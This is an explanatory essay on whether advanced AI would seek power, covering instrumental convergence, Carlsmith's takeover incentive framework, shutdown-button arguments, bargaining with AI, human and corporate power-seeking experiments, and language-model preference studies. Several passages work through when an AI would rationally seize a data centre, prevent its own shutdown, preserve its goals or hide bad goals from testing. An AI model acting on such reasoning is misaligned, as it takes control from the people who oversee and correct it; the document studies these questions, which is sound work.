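The money would be useful to her in every row. This is why Carlsmith thinks that talk of "instrumental convergence" often hides the incentive prerequisites, and he says he left the idea "too amorphous" in some of his own earlier work. People identify one part of a system's motivation that power would serve, then treat it as explaining what the whole system will do. *The Veto Variable (2026)*, which argues that many goals give an agent a reason to avoid human override, accepts a similar limit. A shutdown must set back any goal that the agent still needs time to achieve. But we have "an incentive, not a prediction" until we know how large that loss is compared with everything else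 the agent cares about.

Carlsmith expects future AI agents to meet the agency and motivation prerequisites, or come close, because companies are trying to build systems that can run a long project or a business. He is less sure about time horizons. Many useful tasks are short, but some, such as managing a retirement portfolio, are long. A system could also acquire a long horizon by accident. For example, a system trained to be harmless might come to care about preventing harm in the distant future. He thinks the case for the incentive prerequisites is much less clear, even for superintelligent systems.

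### When success is nearly certain

Carlsmith thinks earlier writers could ignore most of this because they imagined a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to take over the world. If such a system could take over very easily and in many ways, it would have little reason to worry about failure. Its inhibitions would matter less too. If it hated lying, for example, it could probably find a way to take over without lying. Taking over would then be rational as long as the system preferred a world it controlled to the best world it could have otherwise.

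This argument works better against some inhibitions than others. A system that is averse to lying can look for an honest route to power, but a different route doesn't help a system that is averse to ruling people against their will, because every route ends in that outcome. In Carlsmith's terms, this second aversion lowers the value of the prize itself.

Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" but not obvious that the first superintelligence would have a decisive advantage if AI improved extremely fast. Slightly weaker AI systems would already exist, and people could use them to guard computer networks and watch the new system. But people could still lose control if those weaker systems joined the new system's attempt to take power, or separately stopped following instructions.

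People can influence both sides of the comparison. Carlsmith distinguishes motivation control, which shapes what a system wants, from option control, which shapes what it can do. Societies use both to try to prevent crime, by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it hard to get away with. Neither has to work perfectly, because a modest aversion to theft may be enough when theft is also risky.

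### How the goal changes the answer

Suppose an AI system produces one unit of work a day, and its goal is to produce as much as possible before a deadline. It could spend five days seizing a data centre, which would double its output from then on. If it fails, people will switch it off and throw away its work. With a deadline in eight days, it will comply, because complying yields eight units and even certain success would yield only six. With 20 days, complying yields 20 units and success yields 30, so the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 67%. With 1,000 days, the required chance falls to just over 50%, and a longer deadline would barely lower it further, because the data centre only doubles the system's output. If the data centre multiplied output by 100, a chance of slightly more than 1% would be enough with a 1,000-day deadline.

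Whether seeking power is rational also depends on how easily the agent is satisfied. Suppose an agent gets 1% of the world's resources if it complies, all of them if it tries to seize power and succeeds, and none if it tries and fails. If it values every unit of resources equally, trying is rational only if its chance of success is above 1%. If value grows with the square root of the amount, 1% of the resources is worth a tenth as much as all of them, so the chance must be above 10%. If the agent can't use more than 1%, it has no reason to try, however likely it is to succeed.

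In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales calls a goal broadly scoped if it applies over long periods and at large scales. A share-trading system has a broadly scoped goal if it aims to make money with no limit on how much, when or how. Its goal is narrow if it aims only to give good advice, within the next minute, about a particular trade. By Bales's definition, a system with a narrow goal also doesn't care about tiny improvements in its chances of success, so a maximiser that keeps using resources to check that it really has 32 paperclips doesn't have a narrow goal.

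Most agents also want more than one thing. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) points out that survival can help with one of an agent's goals while conflicting with another, such as respecting what people want. To predict what the agent will do, we need to know all its goals and how much weight it gives to each. This is especially true when predicting whether an agent would cause a catastrophe, because a catastrophe would set back many of the goals it might have.

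Thorstad also discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley about agents that can affect the chance that somebody presses their shutdown button. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what happens as a result of interfering with the button, not about whether it interfered. An aversion to interfering would make that assumption false. Thorstad compares this with a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but drops it when Thorstad asks.

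### What does it mean to promote a goal?

The inequality compares seizing power with a particular alternative, but Bostrom's thesis doesn't name one. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that the thesis no longer supports its alarming conclusion once we name the alternative. Almost all philosophers accept that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. So if nearly every superintelligent agent has a reason to try to acquire extreme amounts of resources, then trying must promote nearly any goal, and whether it does depends on what "promote" means.

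On the probabilistic account, an action promotes a goal if it raises the probability that the agent will achieve it. But it is hard to say what we should compare that probability with. If a job applicant called Artie is sure to get the job unless he pesters the department, doing nothing seems to promote his goal. Yet doing nothing could never promote a goal if we compared the probability of success with what it would be if the agent did nothing, because the two would be the same.

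We also can't judge whether an action helps achieve a goal by comparing the goal's probability given the action with its probability just beforehand. Suppose Artie, now employed, has a 95% chance of tenure if he publishes regularly, 75% if he publishes occasionally, and 0.1% if he never publishes. He is very likely to publish regularly, so his overall chance is about 91%. Publishing occasionally would lower this to 75%, so by this test it would work against his goal, even though it gives him a far better chance of tenure than never publishing.

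Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only compared with some other action. Publishing occasionally promotes Artie's goal compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Instrumental reasons then need a comparison too, and leaving it out can make them sound more frightening than they are. Whatever a man called Brett wants, he probably has a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison. We should worry about this only if he is likely to face that choice.

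Similarly, almost any agent has a reason to pursue extreme resources rather than none. This is dangerous only if the agent has no other options, and Sharadin suggests that we could prevent that situation by giving every agent, including AI systems, a basic income. A reason to pursue extreme resources rather than moderate ones would be much more worrying, but many goals don't provide one. If you want to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop, a million dollars is no better than one dollar. If you want to be middle-class, extreme wealth would defeat your purpose.

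On the other leading account, which defines promotion by fit, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like the one the goal describes. Each grain of sand an agent counts brings the world closer to one in which it has counted them all. But acquiring a huge fortune doesn't in itself make the world a better fit for that goal, or for the goal of buying gum. The fortune might make a complete count more likely, but treating that as promotion means returning to the probabilistic account.

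Sharadin considers the objection that Bostrom had open-ended goals in mind, such as calculating the digits of pi, for which more resources always seem to help. He replies that nobody has shown that most superintelligent agents would have such goals. Like Gallow, he distinguishes having resources from pursuing them, since trying to get extreme resources is usually harder than trying to get moderate ones and can fail in worse ways.

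A defender of the prediction can accept nearly all of this. Carlsmith's framework compares the best rogue plan with the best alternative, so it doesn't need a general theory of what promotes a goal. A defender can add that the probability of achieving a goal is the wrong measure when an agent cares about how much it achieves. For example, an agent could never finish calculating pi, but more resources would let it calculate more digits. These replies support the argument for agents with open-ended goals and good prospects of success, but not the broader claim Sharadin targeted, that an agent has a dangerous reason to seek resources almost whatever it wants.

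### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler's argument against goal preservation, which they call the timing problem, is that once an agent abandons a goal, it no longer has that goal to fail at. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Bostrom's thesis relies only on means-rationality, which they think doesn't forbid giving up a goal.

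This fits the common "wide-scope" view of what means-rationality requires, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes. Suppose you intend to run a marathon, believe that you must train for it, and don't intend to train. On this view, the combination is irrational, and you can escape it by training, by giving up the marathon, or by ceasing to believe that you need to train. Critics object that these responses aren't equally rational, and that dropping the belief seems worse than the other two.

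The obvious reply, as with Sia's choice between an apple and a banana, is that the agent decides while it still has the goal. Even if it breaks no rule by neglecting the goal later, abandoning the goal seems a poor way to get what it wants now.

Whether this reply succeeds depends on how an agent judges its future. Suppose a system that wants paperclips has two options. It can make ten today and ten tomorrow, or it can make eleven today in a way that changes its goal, so that tomorrow it will want cakes and bake ten. If it judges both days by its present goal, the first option scores 20 and the second scores 11. If it judges each day by the goal it will have that day, the first scores 20 and the second scores 21.

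*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* sets out the standard argument for goal preservation. That argument assumes the first kind of agent, as does Gallow's argument for a bias toward desire preservation.

So the timing problem shows that means-rationality alone doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, but not that the agents Omohundro and Bostrom described would give theirs up. In an online discussion of the paper, Southan says that it "has a narrow target" and that AI systems might preserve their goals for other reasons. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR (2026)*, a study of language models during training, similarly concludes from the timing problem and Gallow's work that the safety concern remains, but that supporters of the thesis need more evidence.

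### When does gaining power mean taking it from people?

Bales argues that even if an AI system decides to seek power, it doesn't follow that people will lose any. The inference that one side's gain in power is another's loss equivocates between two kinds of power. Power-to is the capacity to do things, and this is the kind that helps with many goals. Power-over is the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't, and only this kind always requires someone to be subject to it. For example, a researcher who discovers a cure for cancer may become rich and able to do much more, while patients also become able to do more.

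"Disempowerment" has several meanings too. Bales distinguishes three:

| Form | What people suffer or lose | How AI could gain power without it |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | AI systems have illegitimate power over them | It develops new technology and controls nobody |
| Incapacitation | The capacity to build good lives, including getting food, shelter and company | It gets rich and hires people on good terms |
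| Disenfranchisement | Humanity's influence over the direction of civilisation | It pursues a small project and leaves public decisions alone |

People could live well and govern themselves but have no say in most of what happens. This could be the case if AI systems left people most of the Earth's resources and used the rest of the galaxy to build their own civilisation. Domination doesn't have to make daily life much worse either, and not all power over people is domination. For example, a basketball coach has power over the players, but they consent to it and benefit from it.

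Bales gives two reasons why a system that wanted power-to might also seek power over people: to use their labour and to stop them from interfering. Both reasons apply only if the system's abilities fall within a certain range. A system that is too weak can't control people, while one that is strong enough may have little use for their work and little to fear from them. AI might pass through this range as it improves, but Bales allows that the range might not exist.

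The competition for resources doesn't depend on this range. A system could take land, energy or factories that people need without wanting anything from the people themselves. Bales cites a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, that even the atoms in our bodies would be useful to an AI. A system would have to be extremely hard to satisfy to take those too. If there weren't too many AI systems and all of them had modest goals, they would probably leave enough for everybody else.

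Two sides with conflicting aims may do better by making a deal than by fighting. Suppose people and an AI system want the same 100 units of resources, fighting would destroy 20 of them, and the winner would take the rest. If the AI has a 90% chance of winning, it can expect 72 units from fighting and people can expect 8. Both would do better with any peaceful division that gives the AI more than 72 and people more than 8. Bales makes the same point about countries, which often trade for what they could try to take by force. People could also find allies among other AI systems.

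However, a deal has to last. If the AI expects people to build a rival or switch it off later, it may prefer to fight now. If the AI is growing stronger, people worry that it will keep the deal only until it no longer needs to. If its chance of winning rises to 99%, people can expect only 0.8 units from fighting, so they might accept a peace that leaves them very little. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that humanity could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than itself. They add that deterrence might have to work for thousands of years, and that even countries run a serious risk of causing catastrophes over periods that long.

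People could also lose influence without any AI system deciding to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that voting and consumer choice may become less effective ways of controlling society as AI replaces human work and thinking. The inequality at the start of this section doesn't help predict this kind of disempowerment, which doesn't require an AI system to seek power.

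Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if we grant Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's assumptions about vastly superhuman systems with broadly scoped goals. But Bales thinks the arguments for those assumptions are speculative, and expects that AI won't seek power insatiably.

### How badly misaligned would a system have to be?

Valuing green tea slightly too much wouldn't lead a system to disempower humanity, so Thorstad describes two more severe kinds of misalignment that might. In catastrophic underweighting, a system cares much less than it should about some kinds of human disempowerment. In rapid swamping, it values some other goal so highly that achievable progress toward it would outweigh the harm of disempowering people.

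Thorstad accepts that training often goes wrong. A system rewarded for reducing the number of tomatoes that looked dry learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, began to collect keys and ignore the chests. But these were very simple systems, and Thorstad argues that language models understand much more about what people want. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours to test cancer treatments faster. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would do this if its sole aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons.

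That exchange is some evidence that developers won't have to write down every human value in advance. It is weaker evidence about what a system would do with real power, because a system can understand people's values without sharing them. People who expect severe misalignment also argue that nobody yet knows how to ensure that a system has the goals its designers want. They add that testing may not reveal bad goals, because a system might hide them.

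They can also reply that a goal can have extreme results without looking extreme. Suppose a system assigns a value of one million to people remaining in control and one to each scientific calculation it completes. In its ordinary work it completes a few thousand calculations, so it always puts people first. If taking over would let it complete a billion, the calculations would outweigh keeping people in control. This is rapid swamping, but nobody would have noticed anything wrong beforehand. If the total value of the calculations levelled off before it reached a million, the same system would never have a reason to take over, however much power was available.

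The severity required also depends on the chance of success. A system that gets 0.98 by complying is almost completely satisfied but would still try to take over if it had a 99% chance of succeeding. Southan also finds it plausible that, if AI systems tend to protect their own preferences as humans do, getting those preferences even slightly wrong might lead a powerful system to conclude that more power would better satisfy them.

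These replies don't fully answer Thorstad's doubt, because each needs a further assumption. Slight misalignment is dangerous if a system has a goal without limits that can outweigh its concern for people, or if it can take over with hardly any risk. But a system might also value human freedom without limit, in which case the harm of taking over would grow along with the opportunities. Neither side has settled the empirical question of whether training tends to limit the goals that compete with human freedom, or the concern for freedom itself.

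## What do people, companies and states show about power-seeking?

The arguments so far have mostly been about idealised agents, but we can also look at real ones. People with very different aims try to earn money, gain influence and stay alive. Car makers, charities and universities all raise funds, and governments of every kind guard their borders. If agents this varied seek power, it seems reasonable to expect AI agents to seek it too.

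This argument from known agents has some advantages over the theorems. It bears directly on Goal Pursuit because it concerns what agents actually do, and it doesn't require assuming that people or companies maximise expected utility. But it is an analogy, and it works only if whatever makes people and organisations seek power will also operate in AI systems. The examples that come to mind are also a biased sample, because presidents and large companies are conspicuous for having sought power and got it, while somebody who is happy with a small shop attracts little attention. Human aims also vary less than they seem to, because everybody needs food, shelter and some cooperation from others.

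### Hobbes on insecurity

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that all people have a "perpetual and restless desire of power after power". He thought this was because people want to be sure that they can satisfy their future desires as well as their present ones.

Hobbes thought that even people who would be content with moderate power seek more, because they can't otherwise be sure of keeping what they have. For example, a farmer may have just enough land to feed a family. If the neighbours might seize it, the farmer has reason to hire guards and will need more land to pay them. The neighbours then have reason to hire guards too. Competition makes this worse, because one way to get what you want is to kill, subdue or drive off whoever else wants it.

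The farmer doesn't need more land to farm well, so this case differs from the usual argument that a machine would seek more resources to do more of its task. How much power the farmer seeks depends on how dangerous the neighbours are. Hobbes's remedy was a ruler strong enough to protect everybody from one another, which would remove much of the reason to keep acquiring power.

### Do people want power as a means or as an end?

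Hobbes's farmer wants power as a means to something else, but people may also have the evolved drive toward power that Ngo described. If ambitious people had more surviving children, those children could inherit the ambition without working out why it was useful.

An AI system might not share this drive, so the more the drive explains human ambition, the less we can infer about AI from that ambition. The drive would still be evidence for Goal Realization, since it presumably evolved because power helped people reproduce in many circumstances. It would be much weaker evidence for Goal Pursuit.

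Everyday behaviour rarely shows whether someone wants power as a means or as an end. *Who wants Power?* (Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 2025) quotes a test that the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested in 1938. A politician who wants power as a means enters politics to get a particular measure passed, while one who wants it as an end will adopt whatever programme is likely to win. Few politicians will say which they want, so economists have designed experiments in which control brings no material advantage.

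### Paying to stay in control

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) studied pairs of people in which one, the principal, could make a decision or delegate it to the other. Either choice led to a gamble. The experiment measured how good the gamble from delegating had to be before the principal would give up control. Later, the same people were asked to value both gambles with no decision attached. Most valued the gamble they had required for delegating more than the one they got by keeping control, so they had been giving up money to keep the decision.

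Neri and Rommeswinkel (2014) report in *Decision Rights* that this extra value was higher when more money was at stake and when the two people's interests were more closely aligned. The second result is surprising if people keep control mainly to protect themselves from a partner who wants something else. But Bartling and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether principals liked affecting somebody else's pay or disliked letting somebody else affect theirs.

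In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) looked only at control over one's own pay. Participants previewed questions from a quiz they were about to take and from an anonymous partner's quiz, then estimated their own and their partner's chances of answering correctly. Next, they made a series of choices between a bet that paid $20 if they got a particular question right and a bet that paid $20 if their partner got a different question right. If a participant gave herself a 60% chance and her partner a 70% chance, betting on herself was worth $12 and betting on her partner $14, so choosing herself would cost her $2 on average.

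Owens and colleagues found that participants bet on themselves 64.9% of the time. Someone with the same beliefs who cared only about expected money would have done so 56.4% of the time. The average participant would give up 8% to 15% of the expected earnings from these bets to stay in control. Overconfidence doesn't explain the gap, because the 56.4% figure is based on the chances that participants themselves stated.

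Neri and Rommeswinkel studied why people value having control. One player in each pair bid for the right to make a choice that affected both players' pay. Across rounds, the right varied in how much it let the bidder determine their own pay, determine the other player's pay, or stop the other player from determining the bidder's pay. After allowing for attitudes to risk, the researchers estimated that participants valued the right itself at about 20% of the difference between the best and worst outcomes. A dislike of interference best explained the behaviour of 56% to 77% of participants, and there was only weak evidence that people enjoyed power over others.

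### Paying for power over somebody else

*Preferences for Power* (Pikulina and Tergiman, 2017) also found people who enjoy power. In the experiment, player A could accept $12.30 for each player, or pay for the right to set player B's pay anywhere from nothing to $16.30. The price varied and went up to $2. Suppose A pays $1 and gives B the maximum. A may be generous or may enjoy deciding. To tell these apart, the experimenters later offered A a choice between $12.30 each and the result A had chosen before, $11.30 for A and $16.30 for B. A generous player should choose the earlier result again. A player who had paid for the power to decide should take the $12.30, because paying no longer brings any extra power.

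About 28% of participants paid for power without caring about the resulting split, and they would give up more than a tenth of their potential earnings for it. About 47% had the preferences that standard economic models assume, and never paid for power. The preference for power nearly disappeared when paying only let a computer set B's earnings at random, which may help explain why Neri and Rommeswinkel found so little of it. It also nearly disappeared when B was a charity rather than a person.

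Gomez-Martinez and Herz ran a larger test online with 1,800 people in the United States, Mexico, the United Kingdom, Germany, Poland and Portugal. For each participant, they first looked for two ways of dividing points between two strangers that the participant thought equally good, such as 2,000 each or a split of 3,000 and 1,410. They then asked how much the participant would pay to choose between them instead of letting another person choose. Since the participant liked both divisions equally and chose in private, neither the outcome nor a wish for status could explain paying.

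Of the 1,514 people with an identifiable point of indifference, 41.4% would give up points to make the choice, 39.8% would give up none, and 18.8% would give up points to avoid making it. Those who wanted the power would give up an average of 8.2% of their points, but the average across everyone was only 2.5%.

A good many people therefore want some power for its own sake, which is a reason not to treat all human ambition as evidence of instrumental reasoning. But these experiments can't show how much ambition this desire explains, because they deliberately remove the money, status and safety that power usually brings. They also don't show that the desire is inherited. A child who gets what she wants more often when she is in charge might come to enjoy being in charge, and an AI system could conceivably learn a similar desire in training. The behaviour of the people who paid to avoid power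 also shows that an agent can be capable of using power and still not want it.

### LeCun and Zador against Russell

In a September 2019 *Scientific American* article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that an evolved drive explains nearly all human power-seeking. They compared intelligence to horns, which can help an animal dominate others but don't make it want to. They thought we tend to confuse intelligence with dominance because the two went together among our ancestors. In their view, AI systems never needed a survival instinct because they never went through natural selection. They noted that female Asian elephants are intelligent and live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates, and suggested that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

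*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the online argument that followed. Stuart Russell replied that a machine needs no such drive. He described a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee, in a simple world where a human might switch it off and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If there is a 1% chance that the human will switch it off, the robot gets the coffee 99% of the time without pressing the button and 100% of the time by pressing it. The best policy is therefore to press the button, although nobody gave the robot a wish to survive or dominate.

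Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation", and he was right within his model, where pressing the button has no downside for the robot. Zador objected that killing people is risky because others will retaliate. If pressing the button gave other people a 2% chance of stopping the robot, the robot would get the coffee only 98% of the time and would do better to leave the human alone. Zador added that a robot powerful enough to ignore retaliation could find other ways to survive, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is also something we are trying to avoid. Zador's alternative is therefore still a form of power-seeking, even though it involves no killing.

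LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee, which is true of a single errand but not of a standing job to bring coffee every morning. He thought people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and compared this to building cars without brakes. Russell cited Facebook in response, which by LeCun's account had once maximised clicks and later stopped. LeCun saw this as an ordinary example of people correcting an objective with bad side effects, while Russell thought it showed that capable people had already put the wrong objective into a very powerful system.

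LeCun used evidence from animals to argue that instrumental goals motivate behaviour much less strongly than built-in ones. If they didn't, he asked, why wouldn't solitary animals such as orangutans try to dominate others? But an orangutan may not be able to plan far enough ahead to see the benefits of dominance, and dominance may be of little use to an animal that lives mostly alone. Humans, who can plan, will work for years toward things that nobody has an instinct for, such as an accountancy qualification or a pension.

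The economic experiments support part of each side's case. LeCun and Zador were right that people want control beyond what it gets them, since some participants wanted power even when it was of no use to them. Human behaviour therefore probably exaggerates how much power a purely instrumental reasoner would seek. But Russell's argument never depended on human behaviour. His model shows that a robot with no taste for power can still have a reason to seek it. Neither the experiments nor the model shows how often an AI system would have a strong enough reason. Turner's *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* similarly argues that the participants should have debated how likely power-seeking is to be optimal, given what we believe about AI systems' objectives, or how likely systems are to learn it.

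### Could AI systems evolve?

LeCun and Zador's premise that AI has not gone through natural selection may also become less true. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) treats natural selection as a reason to expect dominant AI that is separate from instrumental convergence. If systems copy themselves with small variations, those best at evading our attempts to delete them will leave the most copies, as with bacteria that resist antibiotics. This can happen without any system reasoning that survival would help it achieve a goal.

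People can also select which AI systems gain control. In *Survival of the Fittest*, Hendrycks (2023) imagines a chief executive whose AI assistant starts by drafting emails and suggesting purchases. The executive gives it more control as it becomes better at its work than the employees. Competition could spread such systems even if none of them tried to gain control.

But selection doesn't always favour dominance. Dogs descend from wolves and are much easier to live with, because people kept and bred the animals that suited them. If companies keep the AI systems that customers trust and delete the rest, selection could produce obedient systems. Selection would be more worrying if customers and companies mainly judged systems by their results and couldn't see how the systems got them.

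### Companies that haven't taken over

Companies seem to offer a better test than people, because they have no testosterone that could explain why they seek power. Grace rewrites the argument for catastrophe with "corporation" in place of "AI system". In this version, companies are goal-directed because people benefit from goal-directed companies. Their goals differ from humanity's, and a company that cares only about revenue might be useful for a time before gathering enough influence to do serious harm. Companies can also do things far beyond what any individual can do. The same reasoning would imply that companies will probably take control of the future from people, but most of us don't expect that.

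Grace agrees that companies seek power and cause real problems. Their behaviour therefore supports Goal Pursuit, and it is the step to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit that looks doubtful. If companies are safe because they consist of people, or because they aren't intelligent or coherent enough, then the argument about AI should mention these differences and show that they matter. (Companies are presumably pseudo-agents, but so, on Grace's account, are people and AI systems.)

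Russell found companies less reassuring. He described fossil fuel companies as maximisers of a fixed objective that anticipated global warming decades ago and outwitted the rest of the human race to keep burning carbon. LeCun replied that laws usually correct the aims of companies and governments, though he considered the occasional failures a more immediate existential threat than AI. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher in the debate, worried that as agents become more powerful, mistakes do more harm and leave less time for correction. Climate change is a good reason to worry about badly chosen objectives, because it shows that an organisation can do enormous harm without trying to disempower humanity.

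The most important difference between companies and AI is probably that companies depend on people. A company that tried to take over the world would need its staff to carry out the plan, and they could refuse, resign or tell a journalist. Its managers and owners also have families who would have to live with the result. An AI system that could do all the work itself would not need staff. One that couldn't would still need people to run power stations and make computer chips, though it might be able to get their help by deceiving or paying them.

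Speed matters because laws and courts work slowly. A company that finds a harmful way to make money usually needs months to expand it, which gives regulators some time to react. Software could expand a similar scheme in a day. Speed helps less when a plan needs factories or experiments, because faster thinking doesn't speed up the physical processes involved.

AI systems can also be copied, whereas a growing company has to hire and train strangers, whose ambitions may conflict with its aims. An AI system can have as many copies as there are computers to run them, each with the same skills from the start. A reader who replied to Grace's essay argued that AI systems would also coordinate better with one another than with people, because they communicate faster. But identical copies don't necessarily cooperate. If each copy cares about its own survival, their goals differ.

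Copying is especially important because, as Grace also argues, most human power comes from sharing knowledge and working together, not from individual intelligence. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. A single AI system somewhat cleverer than any person would therefore be more like a gifted employee than a company. A million copies might be more like a country, though Grace notes that they would still lack the rights and property through which people usually gain influence. For instance, their earnings would normally go to their owners.

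### States that want to survive

States depend less than companies on outside permission because no world government can enforce the law against them, so they more closely resemble Hobbes's farmers. Two well-known theories of international politics assume that states want to survive, but differ on how much power states will seek.

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that states care first about maintaining their position, not about getting as much power as possible. A state that becomes too strong frightens others into arming themselves or forming an alliance against it, the way much of Europe eventually allied against Napoleon. So a state that wants to survive often does best with a moderate amount of power.

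John Mearsheimer argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that great powers have reason to keep seeking more power. No state can be certain what its rivals intend or how much power it will need, so it is safest being much stronger than its neighbors. He also thought alliances often form slowly, because each threatened state hopes another will do the fighting. His main example of success is the United States, which came to dominate the Western Hemisphere.

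The same goal can support both conclusions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a state has a 90% chance of surviving the century if it stays as it is. If it expands, the chance rises to 97% if its rivals do nothing but falls to 60% if they unite against it. Expanding then makes survival more likely only if the chance that they unite is below about 19%. Waltz and Mearsheimer could agree about what the state wants and still disagree about what it will do, because they expect its rivals to react differently.

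This is a serious problem for inferring unlimited power-seeking from a goal such as survival. Even for states, whose behaviour historians have recorded for centuries, specialists disagree about whether the inference holds. But neither theory requires states to be greedy or aggressive by nature, so both support Russell's view that an agent can have a reason to seek power without an evolved drive to dominate.

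Mearsheimer did not expect any state to rule the world, mainly because it is hard to send armies across oceans and conquer a distant great power. But he made an exception for a state with such clear nuclear superiority that its rivals couldn't strike back. An AI system with a decisive strategic advantage would be in a similar position. Its rivals' reactions would hardly matter, so Waltz's reason for restraint would no longer apply.

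### Which limits would apply to AI?

People, companies and states all seek some power, but something usually stops them from seeking or getting all of it. The analogy with AI depends on whether AI would face the same limits.

| What limits power-seeking | Where it works now | When it would limit AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is invulnerable | Individuals: even the strongest person has to sleep | While people or other AI systems could still stop any one system |
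| Dependence on willing helpers | Companies: staff can refuse or report a crime | While people run essential parts of the economy and can see what they are helping with |
| Rivals that unite | States: alliances form against a conqueror | If other AI systems side with people, or at least against the strongest system |
| Concern for others | Most people, most of the time | If training produces it and it survives in new situations |

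Hobbes assumed that people are similar enough in body and mind that none can expect to dominate the rest. This makes everybody insecure, but it also makes a bid for total power foolish. AI systems could differ from people, and from one another, far more than people differ from each other. While they are roughly as strong as we are, they would have Hobbes's reason to seek some extra power and Waltz's reason not to seek too much. A much stronger system would face fewer threats, so it would have less need to seek power for safety. It would also have less reason to hold back if power served another of its goals.

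Hobbes's remedy is also harder to apply to AI. If an agent seeks power because it feels threatened, we could reduce its power-seeking by making it secure, as a good legal system does for the farmer. But developers want to be able to retrain, replace or switch off their systems, which leaves those systems with very little security. Whether this gives a system a reason to seek power depends on whether it minds being switched off. Evolution made nearly all people mind dying, but developers can at least try to build systems that don't mind being switched off.

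## Do current AI models have goals of the kind the prediction needs?

In 2023 the case for expecting AI to seek power was still almost entirely theoretical. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) judged the conceptual argument strong, citing Bostrom's thesis and the theorems about reward-maximising agents, but knew of no public example of a misaligned AI system seeking power.

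Researchers had found many examples of specification gaming, in which a system does what its objective literally rewards rather than what its designers meant. An OpenAI system playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly because this scored more points than finishing the race. The objective was badly chosen, but pursuing it gained the system no power. Language models had also written that they would like more resources or would prefer not to be switched off. Hadshar pointed out that expressing a wish for power is different from seeking it, and that the models might only have been echoing their training text.

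Several of the six researchers Hadshar interviewed, none of them a sceptic about existential risk, said that experiments were only a small part of their reasons for concern. One explanation for the missing evidence was that the systems of the time weren't capable or goal-directed enough. This explanation could have been used to dismiss any amount of negative evidence, but it also implied that examples should appear as systems improved. Models have improved enormously since then, so we can now look for those examples.

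### What models say they prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a utility function could describe language models' stated preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 models and asked which outcome each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Since a model's answer can depend on which option comes first, they asked each question in both orders and combined the results.

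More capable models had more consistent preferences. For the largest ones, the chance that their preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle, like the fruit trader's, was below 1%. Larger models also rated gambles closer to their expected utility. In 20 small scenarios, they tended to value a situation according to how likely it was to lead to a good result. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, which suggests that the models valued some things as means to others. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

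Mazeika and colleagues rated outcomes by how much power they would give an AI and checked whether models preferred the ones that gave more. Models of all sizes moderately favoured non-coercive power. Most of the larger models strongly disfavoured coercive power, though a few capable models still favoured it. Larger models were also less willing to accept futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. This resembles goal-content integrity, one of Bostrom's five instrumental goals, but the researchers didn't find models resisting such changes.

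In a widely noticed result, GPT-4o appeared to value one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's answers ranked countries when the scale it was given had no neutral point, but consistently valued lives equally, whatever the nationality, when the scale had one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports a similar problem across 24 models. When they could answer that two options were equal or that the choice depended on something, they did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model.

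So forced choices can hide what Thornley calls preferential gaps and make preferences look more complete than they are. A decisive answer to a forced question can't rule out such a gap, though Mazeika and colleagues treat the greater decisiveness of larger models as a sign of completeness. A useful test would be to improve one option slightly, as with the Fabergé egg and the extra dollar, and see whether a neutral model then prefers it.

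The forced-choice method alone doesn't explain why cycles were so rare. If the models had answered each comparison at random, a quarter of all triples would have formed a cycle. The rate for the largest models was below 1%, so they had some stable basis for their answers. That basis may not have been a desire, since a person could rank a hundred surnames by how Italian they sound, without any cycles, and not care about any of them.

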